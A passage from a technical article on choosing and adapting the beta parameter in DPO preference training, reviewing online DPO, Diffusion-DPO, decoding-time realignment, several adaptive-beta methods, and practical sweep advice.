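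The recorded KL divergence at those peaks was 0.061 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.887 for 0.002. This agrees with the standard account, but the original analysis smoothed the KL curve before saving it, so the values aren't direct measurements. Some of the saved values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. The run at 0.1 also reached a slightly higher rating of about 378 at step 260, for which no KL value is available. Raychev and colleagues therefore don't use the results to set a safe limit on divergence.

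A small beta may be safer in online DPO, which trains on new responses sampled from the current model. Ordinary DPO can move probability to responses outside the dataset, and nothing in the loss corrects this. In online DPO, those responses start to appear in the new pairs, where the judge can reject them. Online training also doesn't repeat the same pair over many epochs, so it has fewer chances to widen the margin on any one pair.

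The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it has no matching runs on fixed pairs. Cleaner labels could also have helped, because the judge compared each pair in both orders and the trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

The best beta may also differ in a longer run. This sweep used 40,000 prompts, while the main experiments used 90,000 and a beta of 0.02. In the main experiments, models trained with the same type of judge lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training. A beta of 0.002 might lead to a larger decline over the same period.

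A high rating also doesn't mean that people would prefer the stories. The gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers trained on Reddit votes, and the smaller judges learned from its labels. In one of the main experiments, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge compares stories in pairs, so its ratings can stay high despite this loss of variety.

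### Image and video generators

For image generators, the best beta can be well above 1. A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this by predicting the noise in partly noisy images. Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for these models, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\Delta\ell\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the amount of noise, and $\Delta\ell$ compares squared prediction errors. To calculate $\Delta\ell$, one takes the change in error from the reference model to the trained model for the chosen image and subtracts the same change for the rejected one. It becomes negative when training improves the model's predictions more for the chosen image.

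Beta therefore multiplies a difference in squared errors, so the right value depends on how the code computes them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually represents an image as 16,384 numbers. Averaging the error over these numbers instead of summing it makes $\Delta\ell$ 16,384 times smaller, so beta has to grow by the same factor. Leaving out $T$, which is often 1,000, would also require a beta 1,000 times as large. Values from text models are no guide here, and even two image papers may use different scales.

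In *SIPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO at several betas. After a fixed amount of training, they compared the models using HPSv2, which estimates how much people would like an image. At very small betas, the trained model scored far below the original. The score peaked at a beta of around 1 and fell slightly at 10. Text models show the same general pattern, but at much smaller betas.

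The exact peak is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yang and colleagues give 5 as the best Diffusion-DPO setting for images and 2 as the best for video. The sweep also used one fixed training length, and training length made a large difference in their video experiments. With the video generator CogVideoX-2B, Diffusion-DPO raised the overall score on a video benchmark from 80.91 to 81.16 after 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the score had fallen to 67.28.

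Yang and colleagues trace much of the instability to roughly the first 60 of 1,000 denoising timesteps. Their method, SIPO, reweights the timesteps and limits extreme weights. Its image scores varied little across the same range of betas and stayed above the original model's even at a beta of 0.02.

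## Methods that adjust beta during or after training

Finding the best beta for a new set-up usually means training several models and keeping one. To avoid these extra runs, developers can approximate the effect of other betas after a single run, or let beta change while the model trains.

A method that changes beta can outperform ordinary DPO for reasons unrelated to how it picks the values. Its developers may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. It may also just let the policy move further from the reference model, which a smaller fixed beta or a higher learning rate would have done too.

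### Mixing the trained model with the reference

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that the ideal policy for one beta determines the ideal policy for every other. Dividing beta by a number $\lambda$ raises the exponential in the closed-form optimum to the power $\lambda$:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big]^{\lambda}$$

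The same closed form at the original beta says that $\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, it disappears when the probabilities are normalised, which leaves

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

The formula no longer contains the reward, so it requires only the reference model and the trained model. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the reference model, and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the trained model. For a model trained at a beta of 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to a beta of 0.2, and a $\lambda$ of 10 corresponds to a beta of 0.01.

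Normalising this expression would require a sum over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues apply the mixture one token at a time. At each position a language model computes a logit, or unnormalised log-probability, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Raising probabilities to powers and multiplying them is the same as taking a weighted sum of logits:

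$$\hat\pi(\,\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, h_t^{\beta} + (1-\lambda)\, h_t^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $h_t^\beta$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the trained model and the reference.

The token-by-token version is approximate because it ignores what could follow each token. Under the exact mixture, a token's probability includes an additional factor, the average of $(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\lambda$ over the reference model's possible continuations after that token. This factor is 1 for every token when $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. When $\lambda$ is larger than 1, it gives more weight to tokens that lead to continuations whose probabilities training has changed a lot.

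To see the size of the error, suppose a response starts with token A or token B, each with a probability of one half under the reference model. After A, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference model, and after B it is always 0.5. With a beta of 1, the ideal policy starts with A 53 per cent of the time.

| Target beta | Lambda | Probability of A, ideal policy | Probability of A, token-by-token mixture |
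|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99% | 77% |

The approximation is good near the beta used in training and poor far below it.

The identity also assumes that the trained model is the ideal policy for its beta, which a finite run may not reach. Mixing whole-response probabilities multiplies Delta by $\lambda$ however the model was trained, but retraining at $\beta/\lambda$ does so only if both runs reach their optimum. In the earlier Adam example, Delta ended at 46 nats with a beta of 0.1 and 218 nats with a beta of 0.01. Mixing with a $\lambda$ of 10 would raise the 46 nats to 460, about twice the result of retraining. Under SGD, mixing and retraining can even move the policy in opposite directions. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, cutting beta from 0.0025 to 0.0005 brought the policy closer to the reference, whereas mixing with a $\lambda$ of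 5 would normally take it further away.

### Trying many betas without retraining

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) samples from the mixed logits. A developer trains one model, generates responses at several values of $\lambda$, and compares them.

Liu and colleagues tested how well this matches retraining. In a toy task, they used reinforcement learning with a beta of 0.1 to train a small T5 model to summarise articles. The reward depended only on whether the summary's length fell in a set range. When they applied DeRa to this model, it earned similar rewards to the retrained models at each $\lambda$ and wrote summaries of similar lengths.

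They then trained T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, again at a beta of 0.1, and used six values of $\lambda$ to cover betas from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a large Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates were close to those of retrained models, even at values of $\lambda$ above 1, and both showed that a beta below 0.1 would have been better. In another experiment, DeRa correctly identified a larger beta as better than the one used in training.

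Both summarisation models were trained with reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy and penalises its divergence during training. Good agreement for those models doesn't guarantee good agreement for DPO, where saturation and the length of the run affect the margin differently. Liu and colleagues also applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B, a DPO model trained at a beta of 0.1. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model complied at a $\lambda$ of 0, warned against it at 1, and became incoherent at 10. This shows that $\lambda$ controls the strength of the preference training, but not that a Zephyr retrained at the corresponding beta of 0.01 would also be incoherent.

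DeRa runs two models for every token, so it doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but gives worse results. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising betas and then retraining only at those. This is also the safer use for DPO, since the retrained model can be used to check the approximation.

### What changing beta does to an update

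Methods that change beta during training also change the size of the updates. The gradient on a pair has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which grows with beta while $\beta\Delta$ is below about 1.28 and shrinks above it. If $\Delta$ is 5 nats, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the gradient by about 40 per cent. If $\Delta$ is 30 nats, the same change cuts it by about 90 per cent.

Adam cancels the beta prefactor in the DPO gradient only when beta is constant or changes slowly. If beta doubles for a single batch, that batch's gradient is large compared with the running averages from earlier batches, so the batch has more influence on the model. Raising beta for selected pairs or batches therefore strengthens their updates early in a run and weakens them later.

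### Beta-DPO: a beta for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set beta from the implicit reward margins in each batch. They start from a base value $\beta_0$, usually 0.1, and compute $M_i = \beta_0\Delta_i$ for every pair. The batch then uses

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

where $\bar M$ is the average margin in the batch, $M_0$ is a moving average over recent batches, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly beta responds. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 0.2 above the moving average gets a beta of 0.112 instead of 0.1.

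Before computing beta, the method drops a fifth of the batch. It samples the pairs to keep with weights that follow a bell curve centred on $M_0$, so it usually drops pairs whose margins are far from $M_0$. Wu and colleagues regard a very large margin as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one as a possible labelling error. The method adds three parameters: the share of pairs to keep, the momentum of the moving averages, and $\alpha$.

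The rule is based on an experiment with two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version was the original dataset. For the "high gap" version, Wu and colleagues kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones with responses from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which they expected to be clearly worse. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch on each version, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses. On low-gap pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42 to 33 per cent. On high-gap pairs, a larger beta tended to improve the win rate.

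Wu and colleagues conclude that pairs with a small quality gap are informative and should get a small beta, while pairs with a large gap risk overfitting and need a large one. Saturation is a plausible mechanism, because Delta grows quickly on pairs that are easy to tell apart. But the two datasets also differ in the source of the rejected responses. In the high-gap dataset, these come from a model similar to those being trained, so lowering their probability affects text that the policy would often generate itself. That could make a small beta more harmful even if the quality gap were the same. Separating the two explanations would require varying the quality of the rejected responses while taking them all from one model.

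On the original dataset, the full method beat DPO at all three sizes. The table shows percentage win rates for the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta fixed at 0.1 | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Changing beta only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both | 30.2 | 57.1 |

Filtering produced most of the gain in the small model, while changing beta produced most of it in the large one. The baseline used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Smaller betas did better on this dataset in the low-gap experiment, so a baseline with a fixed beta below 0.1 might have reduced the difference.

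On AlpacaEval 2, beta-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.4 to 43.4 per cent and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 21.0 to 23.6 per cent, though Mistral's raw win rate fell slightly. The DPO baseline for Mistral may have been weak, because Lee and colleagues reproduce a DPO score of 26.8 for what appears to be the same set-up, which is higher than beta-DPO's 23.6.

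The average beta hardly changes under this rule because the threshold follows the average margin, so the method mostly shifts influence between batches. Early in training, it gives more influence to batches with large margins, although Wu and colleagues intend it to treat those batches more cautiously.

They also tried a separate beta for every pair, with $M_i$ in place of the batch average. On a mixture with 40 per cent high-gap pairs, the win rate was 16.8 per cent, against 29.2 for ordinary DPO and 34.9 for the batch version. They attribute this to outliers that receive extreme betas. The formula makes this worse because it has no lower bound. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below the threshold gets a negative beta, which trains the model to prefer the rejected response. Single pairs reach such margins far more often than batch averages do, so an implementation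 needs a floor on beta.

### TR-DPO: moving the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, leave beta alone and change the reference during training. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), comes in two versions. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. The soft update averages the two models' parameters:

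$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups the choices of reference model and beta under one research question. One reason to group them is that changing the reference can have the same effect as lowering beta. If every round of training reaches its ideal optimum and uses the previous round's model as its reference, $N$ rounds at $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/N$.

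Gorbatovski and colleagues give a different reason for resetting the reference. The curvature of the DPO loss contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so the loss surface flattens as $\Delta$ grows. They suggest that this makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probabilities of the chosen responses once it has begun. Resetting the reference returns $\Delta$ to zero and restores the curvature. It also restores the gradient, so a reset could just as easily help by letting a saturated run continue. They acknowledge that a smaller beta would also keep the sigmoid near one half.

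TR-DPO was tested on the toy problem in which DPO moves probability to sequences outside the data. Over 100 runs with different seeds, both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences, while ordinary DPO increased it.

Their best evidence that moving the reference differs from lowering beta comes from comparing models at equal divergence from the original model. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with each method at several betas, then had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Close to the original model, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. As the models moved further away, DPO's scores fell sooner and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. Because the divergence is equal, TR-DPO's gain can't come only from moving further.

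Direct comparisons were less consistent. In GPT-4's evaluations on HH-RLHF, soft-update TR-DPO beat DPO by 42 to 32 per cent with the 2.8-billion-parameter model but lost by 35 to 41 per cent with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With 500 prompts per comparison, the first difference is statistically significant, but the second could be due to chance.

The larger gains came from Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback. DPO scored 18.2 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for soft updates and 27.7 for hard updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from the SimPO paper and didn't rerun that baseline. An epoch has about 470 steps in this setup, so a hard update every 32 steps resets the reference 14 times. In the ideal case, this amounts to dividing beta by 15. A later sweep by the same group found that Llama 3.1 8B did best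 on this data at the highest learning rate they tried, so ordinary DPO runs may often end too early here. A baseline with a much smaller beta or a higher learning rate would have shown how much of the nine-point gain was due to the extra movement.

TR-DPO replaces one sensitive setting with two. The best hard-update interval among those tested was 512 steps for Pythia-2.8B, while the Llama runs used 32. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe applying the soft update at every step, with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 or 0.8. At 0.6, the reference would trail the policy by less than two steps' worth of movement. Delta would then stay close to zero, the sigmoid would not saturate, and under Adam the choice of beta would hardly matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that applies the soft update only once every set number of steps, so beta has some effect between updates. Anyone copying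 a published $\alpha$ needs to know which version it belongs to.

### Epsilon-DPO: testing a slightly different beta

Epsilon-DPO, by Lee and colleagues, adjusts beta for each pair by estimating the policies that slightly smaller and larger betas would produce. It gets these estimates from the logit-mixing identity, using the current policy in place of the ideal one. For a small $\varepsilon$, usually 0.01, setting $\lambda$ to $1+\varepsilon$ estimates the policy for $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, and setting it to $1-\varepsilon$ estimates the policy for $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. DPO already computes the logits of the policy and the reference model, so the estimates need no extra forward passes.

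Let $z$ be the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses. For each pair, the method compares $z$ at the three betas:

- If $z$ falls steadily as beta rises, a smaller beta would separate the pair better, and the pair uses $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$.
- If $z$ rises steadily with beta, the pair uses $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$.
- Otherwise, beta stays the same.

After each step, the average of the pairs' betas becomes the new starting value.

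For a small $\varepsilon$, one can work out what this test measures. Moving $\lambda$ from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$ changes $z$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\big[\Delta - (K_w - K_l)\big]$$

where $K_w$ is the KL divergence of the policy's next-token distribution from the reference's, summed over the positions of the chosen response, and $K_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The two sums come from normalising at every token. With the exact whole-response identity they would be absent, and the test would reduce to the sign of Delta: a smaller beta for pairs that have moved the right way and a larger one for pairs that have moved the wrong way.

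The sums tend to grow with length, so a long chosen response makes an increase in beta more likely. Lee and colleagues print four example pairs that fit this pattern. The method raised beta on two of them, one with a strongly positive margin and one with a strongly negative margin. In both, the chosen response was at least three times as long as the rejected one.

Lee and colleagues found that pairs on which the method raises beta have smaller margins on average, as the formula predicts. They see this as an advantage over beta-DPO, which does the reverse, because they think a larger beta gives confusing pairs a larger gradient. They also argue that the margin is a poor measure of quality, and show a pair with a large positive margin in which the chosen response fails to answer the question and may be mislabelled.

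At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, however, the largest and smallest betas in a batch differ by only 2 per cent, which is too little to shift much influence from one pair to another. The running average of beta can change far more. If half the pairs in each batch lowered beta, 30 per cent raised it and the rest left it unchanged, beta would fall to about 40 per cent of its starting value over 470 steps. Epsilon-DPO may therefore work mainly as a schedule that gradually changes beta for all pairs. One could test this by recording the average beta during a run and then training ordinary DPO with the same schedule.

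Lee and colleagues report the following scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Beta-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| Epsilon-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

With Mistral-7B-Instruct, epsilon-DPO's length-controlled score was 35.6, against 26.8 for DPO. Lee and colleagues got only the epsilon-DPO scores from their own runs and copied the others from earlier papers. For epsilon-DPO, they searched four learning rates and three values of $\varepsilon$, with a starting beta of 0.01. That was the best DPO beta in the paper that introduced SimPO, so the baseline's beta was tuned, but Lee and colleagues didn't run the same learning-rate search for DPO.

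Their comparison on HH-RLHF with Gemma-2-2B, mentioned earlier, is fairer because DPO, epsilon-DPO and both versions of TR-DPO all used the same learning rate and the same four betas, from 0.5 to 0.01. The win rate was how often PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses, rated a model's answer above the dataset's chosen one. Epsilon-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's, and so was its win rate at the same KL divergence. TR-DPO, which updates the reference model, did worse at equal divergence.

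Lee and colleagues' result for TR-DPO conflicts with that of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found that TR-DPO outperformed DPO at equal divergence on the same dataset. The two studies used different models and judges. Lee and colleagues also made hard updates every 128 steps, whereas the benefit in the earlier study grew as the interval rose to 512, and they used only four betas for each front. It is still unclear whether moving the reference improves the trade-off.

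### SP2DPO: a beta for each pair before training

Beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO both rely on the policy's own margins, which reveal little about a pair until the policy has moved. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, instead ask other language models to judge every pair in advance. For each pair, a judge names the main difference between the responses (safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness or style). It also gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for the size of the difference and one for its confidence that the label is right. The product of the two scores, $s$, sets beta:

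$$\beta_i = 0.03 + (0.3 - 0.03)\,s$$

A clear factual error with a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a beta of 0.22. A doubtful difference in style with a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5 gets a beta of 0.057. These betas stay fixed during training, which is otherwise ordinary DPO.

In the default version, three models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) each judge every pair with three different prompts. UltraFeedback's 59,960 pairs therefore require about 540,000 judgements. The annotations can be inspected and reused for any number of models, which is an advantage over a sweep that must be repeated for each model.

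He and colleagues compared SP2DPO with DPO at a tuned global beta, a stronger baseline than a fixed default. SP2DPO had a higher length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 for two of four instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is about what we would expect if the method made no difference. The results are compatible with their more modest claim that SP2DPO is competitive without a beta sweep for each model.

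Someone still has to choose the range of betas. In a later sweep on UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best DPO betas for Llama and Mistral models were 0.003 to 0.01, all below SP2DPO's minimum of 0.03. Those runs started from different models than SP2DPO's, but a schedule could order the pairs correctly and still set beta too high for all of them.

Pairs with clear differences also get the intended stronger updates only until their margins have grown. Fixed loss weights can't reproduce this change during a run, so a comparison with ordinary weighted DPO would show whether the change helps.

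### Two feedback loops

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, a short paper at the AAAI conference, compared several beta schedules with a new one called DualLoop-DPO. A fast loop raises beta on batches where the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy $\tilde H$:

$$\beta = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 4\tilde H)$$

A slow loop adjusts the base value according to a smoothed estimate of the KL divergence:

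$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\,\exp\left(0.01 \cdot \frac{\text{KL} - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

If the divergence stays at twice its target of 0.04, the base value of beta doubles in about 70 steps. Limits keep the base value between 0.05 and 2.0.

The fast loop raises beta to strengthen the updates, while the slow loop raises it to limit the policy's divergence. Both can work under Adam, because a brief increase in beta makes a batch's gradient larger, while a gradual increase mainly makes saturation happen sooner. Under plain SGD, when margins are small, the slow loop would respond to excess divergence by making the steps larger.

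Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs for 120 steps, with four pairs per step and one random seed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the answers to 200 prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 86 per cent of comparisons both against a fixed beta and against a beta that was gradually lowered or raised on a preset schedule. Against beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO, it won 91 per cent according to GPT-4o-mini but only 64 per cent according to Gemini.

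The win rates are not very consistent with each other. In a first test on 50 prompts, the fixed-beta model beat the starting model in 92 per cent of comparisons according to one judge and 84 per cent according to the other. If DualLoop-DPO beats the fixed-beta model 86 per cent of the time, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that it would beat the starting model about 98 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 87 per cent. The judges may have been responding to a difference in style rather than judging quality on a consistent scale.

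The fixed baseline's beta was tuned over only three values, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The largest worked best, so a still larger one might have done better. DualLoop-DPO could use larger values: with a base value of 0.1, an entropy of 0.5 gives a beta of 0.3. All methods used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and Chai tuned the controller's settings on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the main comparison. Those settings include the target divergence, the strength of each loop, the smoothing and the limits, so the method requires choosing several values instead of one.

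A run of 120 steps is also too short to test most of beta's effects. Many pairs will still have small margins, where a larger beta mainly makes the updates stronger, so the results could favour whichever method learns fastest at the start. Chai notes that transfer to larger training runs is untested.

### Adjusting a target margin instead of beta

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue that adaptive methods have been changing the wrong parameter. Their method, RMiPO, keeps beta fixed and varies SimPO's target $\gamma$ from pair to pair. The loss is

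$$-\log\sigma(\beta m - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,D)}$$

where $m$ is the policy's gap in average log-probability, as in SimPO. $D$ measures how much more the prompt does to explain the chosen response than the rejected one. For each response, one takes $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y)\big)$, the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response, and $D$ is the difference. If $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1, a pair with a $D$ of 2 has a target of 0.14, and a pair with a $D$ of zero or less has the full target of 1. Training thus puts more pressure on pairs that the model can't yet tell apart.

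Dividing by $\pi_\theta(y)$ removes the advantage of stock phrases. A response such as "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt, so its raw log-probability is a poor measure of whether it suits a particular one. DPO's reference model removes much of the same bias, as Liao and colleagues point out, but it requires keeping a second model. They report that RMiPO cuts training costs by 15 to 20 per cent.

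Their case against adjusting beta is weaker, because beta also moves the optimum. They argue that beta only rescales the gradient, while $\gamma$ moves the optimum. But the loss depends on $m$ only through $\beta m$, so for a fixed $\gamma$, halving beta doubles the gap $m$ that the policy needs to reach the best value of $\beta m$. In their own test of DPO with Mistral-7B, a beta of 0.01 did fairly well on MT-Bench, while other values did much worse and some scored below the starting model, even though the training curves looked alike.

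Liao and colleagues report that RMiPO did consistently better than standard losses and methods that adapt their parameters during training, using Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models trained on UltraFeedback. The comparison can't show that adapting $\gamma$ is better than adapting beta, because RMiPO also drops the reference model and normalises by length, as SimPO does. Comparing RMiPO with SimPO at a well-tuned fixed $\gamma$ isolates the effect of adapting $\gamma$. Developers still have to choose beta for RMiPO, along with the two limits on $\gamma$.

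## Choosing beta for a training run

Ordinary DPO needs a value of beta before training starts, and most adaptive methods need a starting value too. A sensible way to choose this value is to check which units the loss uses, start near published values, and vary beta and the learning rate together. The developer then compares the trained models by the quality of their answers and their KL divergence from the reference model.

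### Checking the units

Software doesn't always make clear what beta multiplies. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the widely used TRL library, lists 15 losses, all with a default beta of 0.1. The standard loss sums log-probabilities over a response, while an option called `sigmoid_norm` divides each sum by the number of tokens. If responses have 250 tokens, switching to that option and leaving beta at 0.1 is equivalent to using a beta of 0.0004 on summed log-probabilities. In TRL's hinge loss, beta is the reciprocal of the target margin.

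A developer can use a single preference pair to check whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities. After some training, the developer computes the pair's loss by hand both ways and sees which result matches the code's.

The loss before the first update is another useful check. It should be 0.693 if the reference is a copy of the starting model. Any other value means that the reference is a different model, or that something random, such as dropout, makes the two copies disagree. (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. TRL disables it for DPO by default.)

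The maximum text length also affects the scale of Delta. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each prompt and response combined, so training omits the end of a long response, including its end-of-sequence token. Raising the limit adds tokens to the sums, so Delta can grow on the same pairs and the best beta may fall.

### Published starting values

The table lists some well-known recipes for DPO on text. The settings for Tulu 2 come from Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post by a member of the team that trained the model. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) is a guide for customers of the company's fine-tuning service.

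| Recipe | Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO paper, default | Standard, summed | 0.1 | 1 × 10^−6 | – |
| Original DPO paper, Reddit summaries | Standard, summed | 0.5 | 1 × 10^−6 | – |
| Zephyr-7B | Standard, summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Standard, summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 |
| TRL default | Standard, summed | 0.1 | 1 × 10^−6 | 3 |
| OpenAI, recommended starting point | DPO, units not stated | about 1 | – | – |
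| OpenAI, worked example | DPO, units not stated | 0.1 | – | 2 |

The repeated use of 0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choices weren't all independent. The Tulu 2 team copied its settings from Zephyr, and the original DPO paper says that its researchers did not meaningfully tune beta for their summarisation results. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned beta on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for both Zephyr and Tulu 2, their best values were 0.003 to 0.01.

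Differences in training length may explain part of that gap. With TRL's defaults on a single GPU, each step processes 8 pairs, so three epochs over 61,000 pairs take about 23,000 steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for about 480 steps, with the same peak learning rate for their Llama models. The TRL run has about 48 times as many steps. Its small batches give noisier updates, so the policy moves less than 48 times as far, but a beta that suits one of these runs is unlikely to suit the other.

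OpenAI's advice is hard to apply outside its own service. The service accepts betas from 0 to 2, and OpenAI's guide recommends starting around 1, but the guide's example uses 0.1 for a run of 100 steps (400 pairs in batches of 8, for two epochs). OpenAI doesn't give the learning rate or say whether the service sums or averages log-probabilities. If it sums them, a beta of 1 would saturate the loss on most pairs after the log-probability margin shifts by a few nats.

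The learning rates in the table are very low. Interconnects compares the 5 × 10^−7 used for Zephyr and Tulu 2 with a more usual 3 × 10^−4, which is 600 times higher. It credits the lower rate with much of DPO's early success. For LoRA, Hugging Face suggests about 10^−5, ten times its default for full training, so a developer who reuses beta from a full training run for LoRA would need a different learning rate.

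How the pairs are built also matters, because the same beta could act quite differently on different kinds of data. According to Lambert, the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, takes its chosen responses from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and its rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The two responses in such a pair are probably easy to tell apart, so Delta should grow quickly and the pairs should saturate early. The data for Tülu 3 includes responses from the model in training, which may be harder to tell apart.

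For chat data with long responses and summed log-probabilities, a reasonable first grid is 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which covers the range of best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found across all their tasks. For short responses or mathematics, 0.01 to 0.3 is a better starting range. Averaged log-probabilities require multiplying each value by the typical number of tokens in a response.

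### Varying beta and the learning rate together

The effect of changing beta on the policy depends mostly on the ratio between the old and new values, so neighboring values in a grid should differ by a constant factor, such as three. A grid of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 takes nine runs to cover less than a factor of ten, and it includes nothing below 0.1, where most of the best values in recent experiments lie.

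Each beta should be tested with at least two learning rates, because either beta or the learning rate can determine where the policy stops. A sweep over beta alone can therefore mislead. Under the step formula for Adam, if the gradient never faded and one learning rate would take Delta to 100 nats, a rate five times higher would take it to 500.

| Beta | Final Delta, lower rate (nats) | Final Delta, higher rate (nats) |
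|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.03 | 56 | 111 |
| 0.01 | 79 | 218 |
| 0.003 | 93 | 358 |

A developer who used only the lower learning rate would conclude that beta hardly matters below 0.01, since cutting it to 0.003 adds only 14 nats to Delta. At the higher rate, the same cut adds 140. Very different settings can also produce nearly the same Delta, as a beta of 0.003 does at the lower rate and 0.03 at the higher one. In a sweep at only the lower rate, 0.003 could look like the best beta when the training run actually required a Delta of about 100 nats. Under plain SGD, the effects of beta and the learning rate are even harder to separate, because beta also multiplies the size of every step.

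Shortening the runs to save money also skews the choice, because a short run favours a smaller beta. It is safer to keep the full length and try fewer settings. Decoding-time realignment, which mixes the logits of a trained model with those of the reference model, can help the developer decide which way to extend the grid without another training run. If the best result is at the edge of the grid for either hyperparameter, the developer should extend the grid on that side.

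### Measuring the KL divergence

The simplest way to estimate the divergence is to sample one response $y_i$ from the trained policy for each of $n$ held-out prompts $x_i$ and average the log-ratios:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i, \qquad L_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

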